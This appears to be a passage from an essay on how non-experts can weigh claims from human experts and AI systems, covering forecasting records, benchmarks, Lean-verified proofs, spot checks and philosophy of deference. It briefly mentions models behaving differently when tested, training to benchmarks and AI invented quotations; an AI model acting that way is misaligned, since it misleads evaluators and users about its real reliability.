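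The first story would be hard to explain by luck if the founder were the only person who had tried. If Kalshi's prices were fair and he added no money, his chance of turning $35 into $2 million was at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, however he placed his bets. But tens of thousands of people may have tried something similar, and those who lost their $35 would be unlikely to talk about it at a conference. Beating the stock market by 25 per cent is far less remarkable, and some of the many people who try will do it by chance.

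### What an AI's record belongs to

An AI system can have a much more informative track record than most human experts, because it can answer hundreds of questions under the same conditions. The forecasting website Metaculus, for example, runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and scores them as the answers become known (Metaculus, *FutureEval*). Using open questions matters because a model tested on past events may have been trained on text that reports the outcome.

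But a track record covers only a particular version of a model. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the name, so the record under that name may not describe the current model. Old records can also underrate new systems. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters by 20 points per question, but by spring 2026 the gap had almost closed.

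The record also depends on the setup, which is the software that directs the model's research, gives it tools and combines its answers. After surveying 39 developers who had entered its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that when everyone uses leading models, choices about the setup make a much larger difference. Cassi AI's setup, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. A patient who uses a chatbot based on one of those models is not using the system that produced Cassi's record.

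Finally, a good overall record doesn't guarantee reliability on every kind of question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms. On the whole, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, so an event given a 70 per cent chance would happen about 70 per cent of the time. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, where someone who judged the platforms by their overall record would have trusted them too much.

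### AI forecasters against skilled people

The best AI setups are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-term questions with clear outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a score of 0 would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

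| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals have never lost, but chance could easily account for their lead in the last two seasons. Metaculus reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4 for spring 2026, so the bots may have been slightly ahead or still several points behind.

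Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. In summer 2026 they took the top four places, and six of the top ten, on a leaderboard of individual people and bots. Luck should have favoured the bots, because 274 of them had a chance at a lucky high score, compared with only ten professionals. A team of all 274 bots also trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only the best AI setups match skilled people. Douven's 15 models fit the same pattern, as their average forecast was worse than always answering "50 per cent".

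A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions in this test come from data series such as share prices, where machines have a clear advantage because they can look things up quickly. Others come from prediction markets and more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

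The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply published the same month, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in discounting the comparison. It also says that Metaculus's professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which was roughly true until mid-2025 but not in 2026.

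Good Judgment objects that an AI may build a good record by copying other people's forecasts. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5 was shown the current market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. For example, they were certain of a cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so this is a short record.

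A system that repeats the forecasts of an accurate prediction market is useful to a novice who wants an accurate forecast, as long as a market covers her question. If she has already seen the market price, the system's agreement adds almost no information. If nobody is betting on her question, such as whether her own operation will succeed, a track record earned by copying markets is little evidence that the system will be right.

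Tournament rankings are weaker evidence. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus competition that was still running. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close. His work with an AI forecasting company may have influenced him, but it also lets him see the systems' mistakes up close. He says the systems are sometimes overconfident or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

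All these records cover events that are settled fairly soon. In the spring 2026 tournament, for example, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events between January and May. A good score there is weak evidence that a forecast for 2050 is accurate.

### Benchmark scores as diplomas

For most subjects an AI has no forecasting record, but it has test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. A good score is a credential in Goldman's sense, because the people who wrote the test have certified that the system can do what they consider important. As with a degree, a novice has to ask whether systems with high scores also succeed in ways that people who didn't write the test can see.

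Two AI systems with the same test score can differ a great deal in the quality of their work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave these two models and four others tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2 on average. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

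The versions mattered too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions of these two models shared the lead in October, at 65 per cent. Someone who used that result to choose between the new models would have expected no difference.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's benchmark scores may not match its performance in real work. Designers often build benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI, not to compare AI with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train a model for the test, as a school might coach students for an entrance exam. A model trained this way resembles Guerrero's coached expert. If coaching brings both weak and strong systems close to the maximum score, a high score can no longer be used to tell them apart.

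A single index can also hide strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower in her own field. Even the overall difference is doubtful, since Epoch's newsletter of 23 October gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166.

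Assessors also disagree. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 professional tasks, though it calls the model bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be right, because Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and drafting short research articles, while Kan and colleagues cover fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. A patient who wants advice about an operation would learn little from either ranking.

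Levy says someone must assess the assessors, and Epoch does this for AI benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not judge four others because they provided too little information. A novice who relies on these reviews is trusting Epoch, but she learns that a published score may come from a faulty test. Even a sound benchmark may not show how models will behave in ordinary use, because they can behave differently when they are being tested.

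### Questions that leave no record

On some questions, a novice can never get a usable track record. The answer may come too late, as when an astronomer predicts an event in 2130. Or she may see only one of the outcomes she needs to compare. A patient who has an operation can't find out how she would have fared without it. Her surgeon's results for other patients help only if those patients were like her, because a surgeon who turns away the sickest people will have a better record than one who accepts them.

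Track records are little help in choosing between experts on rare disasters, because there are too few events to count. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a certain catastrophe at 2 per cent a year, and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82 per cent if the first expert is right and 99 per cent if the second is, so such a decade would favour the second expert by only 1.2 to 1.

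Other questions have no outcome that could settle them. Whether the nitrogen oxide limit is worthwhile depends partly on how much weight people give to health, convenience and money. Whether the gases do harm below the limit is a factual question, but no doctor can attribute a particular death to nitrogen oxides. The harm would appear only as a small difference between large groups of people. Specialists have to calculate that difference, and Köhler objected to how they had done it.

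In such cases a novice can look at the most similar questions that have been answered. If epidemiologists using Wichmann's methods had correctly predicted how many fewer people would go to hospital after a city closed its main road, she would have some reason to trust those methods on nitrogen oxides too. She would still be assuming that competence on one question carries over to another, which was a poor assumption in Montagnier's case.

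## Checking the argument instead of the arguer

A novice can check some arguments without judging the person or machine that made them. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose you had to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a stranger hands you a list of 300 names, you can look up all 44,850 pairs. If everyone on it is friends with everyone else, the list is right, even if the stranger often lies.

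This is close to direct argumentative justification, in which a novice believes a conclusion because she can assess the argument for it. It also holds up well against AI, since eloquence can't change whether two people are friends on Facebook. But few arguments are this easy to check.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the most thorough checks. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that a computer usually does the checking. The program most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

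To prove in the proof checker Lean that 3 is odd, you have to supply a whole number *k* for which 3 = 2*k* + 1. Lean accepts 1 and rejects 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A long proof contains many small steps, and each has to follow from definitions and earlier results. Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the steps, so it rejects an invalid step even if the author is famous or writes persuasively.

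On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of calculating a number from a square grid of numbers. In a three-by-three grid, there are six ways to pick three numbers so that no two share a row or column. Multiplying the numbers in each pick gives six products. The permanent is the sum of all six, while the determinant adds three and subtracts the other three. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) gives the example of a grid containing 1 to 9 in order, which has a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0.

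A 20-by-20 grid has more than two quintillion such products. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The new theorem rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent if the calculation uses only addition and multiplication. As the grid grows, the number of steps must eventually outgrow any fixed power of its size.

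Anthropic's proof has about 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's has about 440,000, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). The report also says that no human mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's proof. Even so, Aaronson says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean versions certify both proofs well beyond what a journal would normally require. A novice who can't follow a line of either proof can therefore be very confident that the theorem is true.

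Specialists sometimes have to accept a proof without following it too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some important proofs in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had lingering doubts about a proof of his own. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team verified it with only minor corrections, even though they didn't fully understand it.

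Until recently, few proofs were checked this way because people had to translate them into formal language by hand. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI has therefore made mathematical arguments easier to check as well as to produce.

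### The checker and the statement

The novice still has to trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. According to the conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report.

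Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof software, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in their favour. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every mistake the AI found.

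Lean now comes with four extra checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) acknowledges that the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still introduce bugs, and that the proof assumes standard set theory is consistent. But a false theorem would have to get past several differently built programs. Breitner (2026), who designed con-leche, adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

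A more ordinary danger is that the formal statement doesn't mean the same thing as the English sentence. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and leave it to humans to manage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

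People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a definition accidentally describes something that can't exist, every claim about it is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of any such claim.

The code may also prove less than the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with accompanying Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of them the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a novice who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that the code proved the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

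A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how people can deal with these risks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
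- Dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A novice would struggle to repeat these checks. Even Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to run Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. But reporting whether a program accepted a file takes little expertise, much like reporting whether an eclipse happened. Vetting the theorem's statement takes some expertise, but far less than judging 17 million lines. The statement was already in Mathlib, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.

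A novice should also be careful about what she concludes from a theorem. VP ≠ VNP is a different claim from P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Aaronson says the new proofs raised his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95 to 96 per cent. Lean can make a novice almost certain that VP ≠ VNP, but she still depends on experts like Aaronson to judge whether P ≠ NP.

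A formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written one. An AI may fix a faulty argument while translating it, so the theorem can be true even if the English proof is wrong. This matters to an engineer who wants to use the reasoning, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

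### Tests, sums and sources

Outside mathematics, a novice usually has only weaker checks. If an AI writes a program to calculate mortgage payments, she can run it on a loan whose payments she already knows. A wrong answer proves that the program is faulty, but a program that gets this loan right may still fail on others. A program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90 per cent of the time. If the AI also wrote the tests, they may leave out the same unusual cases as the program. Extensive testing has also found no exception to the Collatz conjecture, but testing can't prove it, because there are infinitely many numbers to try.

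A viewer can also redo arithmetic. Köhler's figure for smokers, a million times the limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre, comes to 40 grams per cubic metre, or about 3 per cent of the weight of the air. She can work this out without knowing any epidemiology, then compare it with a published measurement of cigarette smoke. She has to trust whoever made the measurement, but she can choose someone with no part in the dispute. If the numbers don't match, she has found a flaw in Köhler's comparison, but she still doesn't know whether the limit is justified.

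Looking up a cited source can show whether it exists and whether the arguer described it accurately. Suppose a chatbot tells a 70-year-old patient that a study found exercise as good as surgery for her condition. She may not be able to judge the study's methods, but she can see from its summary that everyone in it was under 40. She can then ask her doctor whether the age difference matters.

Sometimes only a specialist can tell whether a citation supports the argument. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz read OpenAI's proof of a conjecture she had worked on for many years and found its citations "often irrelevant and confusing" (reported in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A novice could have confirmed that the cited papers existed and noticed nothing wrong.

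### Checking a few claims out of many

An AI can make claims faster than anyone can look them up, so a novice may have to check a sample. If a fifth of the claims in a long argument are false, each one she picks at random has an 80 per cent chance of being true. The probability that five checks turn up at least one false claim is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

This also works for shorter arguments. If a conversation contains 37 claims, about as many as the AI made in the 2026 political experiments, and seven are false, the chance of finding at least one false claim is still 67 per cent. The table gives this chance for a long argument.

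| Share of claims that are false | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Spot checks are good at exposing careless sources but poor at finding rare errors. Suppose a novice thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be careful, getting 1 claim in 100 wrong, or careless, getting 20 in 100 wrong. If she checks five claims and finds no errors, she should be 74 per cent confident that it is careful. If she finds at least one error, her confidence should fall to 7 per cent.

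A layperson checking an argument's claims has to pick them herself, at random. If she checks the ones the arguer emphasises, she may be checking the ones the arguer prepared best. If she skips those that are hard to look up, her result won't cover them, and a dishonest arguer has good reason to put false claims among them. If she can't check a claim she picked, she should record it as unchecked rather than assume it is true.

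### False claims for true conclusions, and true claims for false ones

A false claim in an argument doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Someone who argues that the Earth is round may get the date of Magellan's voyage wrong and still be right about the Earth. Even where an argument depends on every step, a mistake only removes that argument's support for the conclusion. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's mathematics papers, none of which had Lean code, but their theorems may still be true.

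A novice who finds a false claim should put less weight on the source's other claims, particularly those she can't check, because the error is some evidence that the source is unreliable. She shouldn't automatically move towards the opposite conclusion, since a careless AI might have made just as many mistakes arguing for the other side.

True claims can also mislead. An advocate for an operation might tell a patient that 90 in 100 people are alive five years later, that the hospital has performed it 2,000 times, and that complications are rare. The patient could confirm all of this in an afternoon. But the advocate might have left out the fact the patient most needs, that 92 in 100 similar patients are alive after five years without the operation.

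She can partly protect herself by asking what each figure should be compared with, and can sometimes ask for the missing number without knowing any medicine. Debate can help partly because an opponent who knows the omitted facts would be more reliable than her own questions.

### Using a second AI as the checker

A novice can ask another AI to check an argument that is too long for her to check herself. This helps most when the AI returns something she can verify, such as the page where a source contradicts the argument or an input that makes a program fail. The AI does the hard search, and she only has to do an easy check. If it says only that the argument is sound, she has a second opinion. If it says the argument is unsound without giving a reason she can check, she again has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree.

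AI can find possible errors very quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in the draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Checking a reported problem takes much less work than reading 940 pages, though in mathematics it may still need a specialist. Finding no problems would have been much weaker evidence, because the AI could have missed an error, and nobody could confirm that there were none without checking the whole draft.

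Moshkovitz also used OpenAI's Astra to read the proof whose citations had confused her. She asked it to state two of the proof's central claims, which it assembled from statements scattered throughout the paper. She could judge the result because she knew the field, but a novice would have to take it on trust.

For an ordinary argument, she can ask the second AI to give, for every claim, a source, a page and the exact sentence that supports or contradicts it. Then she can open five of those sources at random. If the AI misreported a fifth of all the sources, she has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one error. She has to open them herself because an AI may invent a quotation, and asking it whether the quotation is real only gives her another answer to check.

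### Disputes with little to check

Forecasts are hard to check this way. A novice can confirm that an economist quoted this year's inflation figure correctly and did the sums right, but she can't look up next year's figure. Two forecasters may start from the same accurate figures and disagree about whether the future will resemble the past.

In a policy dispute, such as whether to ban diesel cars, a layperson can check the ban's cost in the city's budget and how many cars it would affect. But she can't look up how to weigh drivers' convenience against health, and an AI can write a persuasive case for either side without saying anything false.

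Checking the argument won't always settle a dispute about evidence either, even though such disputes are about facts. Wichmann and Köhler could both have quoted all 400 nitrogen oxide studies accurately and still disagreed about what they showed. Someone could use Lean to prove that an estimate of deaths follows from the data and a list of assumptions, but one of those assumptions would have to be that the studies had found causation and not just correlation, which Köhler disputed.

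## What to believe when an argument cannot be answered

Suppose an AI argues that a well-documented event in ancient history never happened, and a reader goes through the argument twice without finding a flaw. She knows the same system could have written an equally convincing case that it did happen. Even if everything she can check is accurate, she still has to decide how far to change her mind.

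Scott Alexander, who wrote about the AI forecasters, described having this problem with books in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay he first published in 2013 and reposted in 2019. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these theories had to be wrong, yet all had seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

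Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness. If you show him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind. His reason is that false arguments in this field sound as convincing to him as true ones, so finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1).

This reason supports a milder policy than the one he describes. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right, but a ratio of 1 leaves his odds unchanged, and they were presumably not zero. The ratio also depends on how well the reader can find flaws. Suppose 1 in 20 unorthodox claims is true, and a layperson finds no flaw in 95 per cent of the arguments for true claims and 90 per cent of those for false ones. After reading an argument she can't fault, she should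 raise her estimate that the claim is true from 5 per cent to 5.3 per cent. A specialist who finds no flaw in 80 per cent of the arguments for true claims, but only 10 per cent of those for false ones, should raise hers from 5 per cent to 30 per cent.

Alexander applies the policy to himself only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. To find out where she needs it, a reader can deliberately repeat his experience by asking an AI for the best case for each of four incompatible explanations of the same event. If all four seem proven, at least three must be false, and she should give little weight to how convincing she finds the next argument in that field. If only one seems proven, she has some reason to trust her judgement, though the AI may have argued the other three badly.

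### Keeping a belief you cannot defend

Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises a book in which he defends something bolder. He counts a person as open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to become less confident should she spend time on it, find every step compelling and fail to expose a flaw. He thinks people should sometimes be closed-minded in this sense, even about contested subjects such as vaccines, global warming and who shot President Kennedy. His argument runs roughly like this:

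1. You can sometimes know that a contested claim is true even while you face an argument against it that seems compelling at every step and in which you can find no flaw.
2. If you know that the claim is true, you can know that the argument against it is misleading, because its conclusion is false.
3. If you know a fact, you should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
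4. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.
5. So you should sometimes disregard an argument that you can't answer.

A close relative of this argument is called the dogmatism paradox, because it seems to let anyone who knows something ignore all later evidence against it. Fantl accepts the conclusion but doesn't think knowledge survives all counterevidence. If a large number of historians testified that George Washington was not the first US president, you would no longer know that he was. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 1.

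The review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his support for that premise. Surprising evidence counts for more than unsurprising evidence, and an amateur shouldn't be surprised to meet a bad argument that she can't fault. Most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. An expert should be more surprised when she can't find the flaw in an argument, so she may have to give up a belief that an amateur can keep. The layperson and the specialist in the figures above differ in the same way. AI strengthens this part of the case, since nobody should be surprised to meet an argument that a machine can write on request.

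The reviewer agrees that knowledge can survive an unanswered argument but disagrees about why. The logician Graham Priest has argued that a statement and its denial can both be true. A reader who can't fault his argument may still know that he is wrong. The reviewer says this is because she has reason to believe that most expert logicians do find fault with it. Her lack of expertise isn't enough by itself to protect her belief. If a bad argument against climate science would seem flawless to her, a bad argument for it might have fooled her too, so her original belief is also in doubt.

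The reviewer then imagines an expert and a novice who know the same thing and meet the same argument against it. Neither can find a flaw in the argument, and the expert loses that knowledge. It would be odd if the novice, seeing this, kept it. Fantl's answer is that a novice who learns that the expert failed has more evidence than the argument alone, and may lose her knowledge too. If she has only the argument, she can assume that an expert would find the flaw.

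This answer is a large concession, because her confidence now depends partly on what she expects experts to say. It also suggests that she should find out whether specialists have seen the argument and how they responded, instead of trying to refute it herself. Specialists won't have seen an argument an AI wrote this morning, but they may already have published replies to its main points.

A layperson shouldn't insist on seeing experts answer every objection. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy discusses the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi's claim that laypeople lose their warrant for believing experts unless they see the experts address even poor objections. One reason to doubt so strict a condition is that it would let anyone with a chatbot deprive the public of its warrant by producing objections faster than experts could answer them.

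Fantl's defence does little for a listener who had no belief to begin with. A viewer who had never thought about nitrogen oxides before Köhler spoke has no knowledge to protect. Alexander's rule still applies to her, and under it she should leave her odds unchanged.

### What it costs to stay put

The reviewer calls one consequence of Fantl's view "ostrich epistemology". On that view, someone who knows that Washington was the first president, and hears that historians are about to deny it on television, should apparently change the channel so that she doesn't lose that knowledge.

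People can also misapply the advice, since it is meant only for those who know, and many people who are wrong think they know. Fantl replies that this is true of any rule with a condition. The rule that you can serve a dish to someone with a peanut allergy if it contains no peanuts is correct, even though a mistaken cook might kill a guest. But the cook can read the ingredients, while people have no comparable way to check whether they know something or only think they do. Fantl leaves that problem to the rest of epistemology.

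Both policies also lead people to dismiss arguments that are surprising and true, as Alexander admits. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. Which arguments sound strange also depends on where you grew up. He notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange.

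The loss is smaller if someone else examines the argument. Alexander describes doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them and review bodies have assessed the results. Their patients get real advances late but avoid many false ones. A layperson can rely on specialists in the same way, as long as some of them stay open to arguments that she ignores. *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* (Willis, 2026) argues that, under certain conditions, a community may even benefit when some of its members stop listening to the others. But a layperson who waits for specialists to change their minds still has to choose the right specialists.

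### When the trusted sources are the wrong ones

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2018) distinguishes two ways of being cut off from other views. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear those views, and can recover once they do. People in an echo chamber may hear them constantly but have learned to distrust anyone outside the group, so contrary evidence can make them more confident. For example, Edgar Welch believed an online conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was holding child slaves. He went in with a rifle, found no slaves, and surrendered to the police. Users of the forum where he had read the theory decided that he was a paid actor.

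An echo chamber's leaders often predict that outsiders will disagree. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who says that alien ghosts control everyone else and will make them call the group lunatics. When outsiders do, his followers trust him more. They shouldn't, because outsiders would call them lunatics whether or not the ghosts existed, so the successful prediction is almost no evidence for his story. But as long as the followers believe the rest of the story, the outsiders' disagreement isn't evidence against it either.

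Someone can end up in this position without doing anything foolish. Nguyen describes a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She seeks out new sources, investigates them and rejects those that seem unreliable, but she judges them by what she learned at home, so her diligence makes things worse. If she also followed Fantl's advice whenever she thought she knew something, she would be even less likely to get out. Warnings about AI could also keep her there if her community's leaders taught her that any good argument from outside was probably machine-made.

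Nguyen's way out is a "social epistemic reboot", in which a person suspends all their beliefs and starts again with the same tentative trust in everyone. He doubts that most people could do this or would see a reason to. His one example of something like it is Derek Black, whose father raised him to lead a neo-Nazi movement. Black left the movement after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Nguyen thinks the turning point came when Black began to trust an outsider.

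Some subjects make such traps more likely. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders can't see whether its experts succeed and no field with visible successes depends on it. He thinks ethics and art criticism are the most likely examples. A person with bad moral judgement will choose moral advisers who share it, and their agreement will make him more confident, even if he is neither lazy nor malicious. Most empirical fields offer more protection. You can see that planes rarely crash without understanding aeronautical engineering. You can also trust particle physicists because nuclear engineers rely on them and nuclear reactors work.

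### Levy's case against choosing for yourself

Levy concludes from his objections to the individual cues that, in a long-running dispute, applying any of them properly takes expertise that novices don't have. He compares a novice who tries with an expert who commits epistemic trespassing, which means settling a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence oneself. A specialist in how viruses evolve does this if she judges for herself whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable. A novice who decides which side's funding is more corrupting, or whether a field's consensus is groupthink, has even less basis for judgement. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, allow that trespassing can be justified, but only for someone who also has a refined sense of when and to whom to defer.

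Levy argues that people on both sides use the cues. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* respond in the same reasonable way when a source they trust introduces someone as an expert. The cues extend trust from old sources to new ones, so they mainly help people who already trust the right sources.

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem and instead help make her surroundings more trustworthy. When societies grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, they developed substitutes for reputation, including government regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants equivalents for information, which would give reliable news a wider reach and make real experts more visible than charlatans. He acknowledges that whoever ran them would be tempted to abuse their power.

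*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, proposes something similar for AI. Systems would demonstrate their competence and expose their claims to testing, and technical records would show where information came from. These records would give a novice more to check, though she would have to trust whoever kept them.

Goldman could reply that Levy uses the wrong comparison. An expert trespassing on another field is unreliable compared with the specialists he contradicts. But when the specialists contradict each other, the novice can't just defer to them. If she has to choose, her alternative to the cues is a coin toss, so a cue that picks the better expert 60 per cent of the time is an improvement. Levy grants that the cues filter out some unreliable testimony, and that choosing between two answers may take less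 expertise than finding one from scratch, since the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. His hardest cases are long public controversies, where people have already tried the easy checks, whereas a patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree may not have tried any.

Opponents in a dispute also share some starting points. People who disagree about vaccines fly in the same planes and can all see that the planes stay up. If a chain of reliance connects a success like that to a disputed claim, as one connects reactors to particle physics, a novice can use it to correct her trust as well as extend it. This reply doesn't help with Nguyen's cognitive islands. Levy also remains largely right about the teenager, who may do worse by following the cues than by tossing a coin.

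### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies for a listener who has good evidence that an AI system is more reliable than she is. She can let the system's verdict replace her own reasons, a policy Lange calls AI Preemptionism, or she can weigh the verdict together with those reasons, which he prefers.

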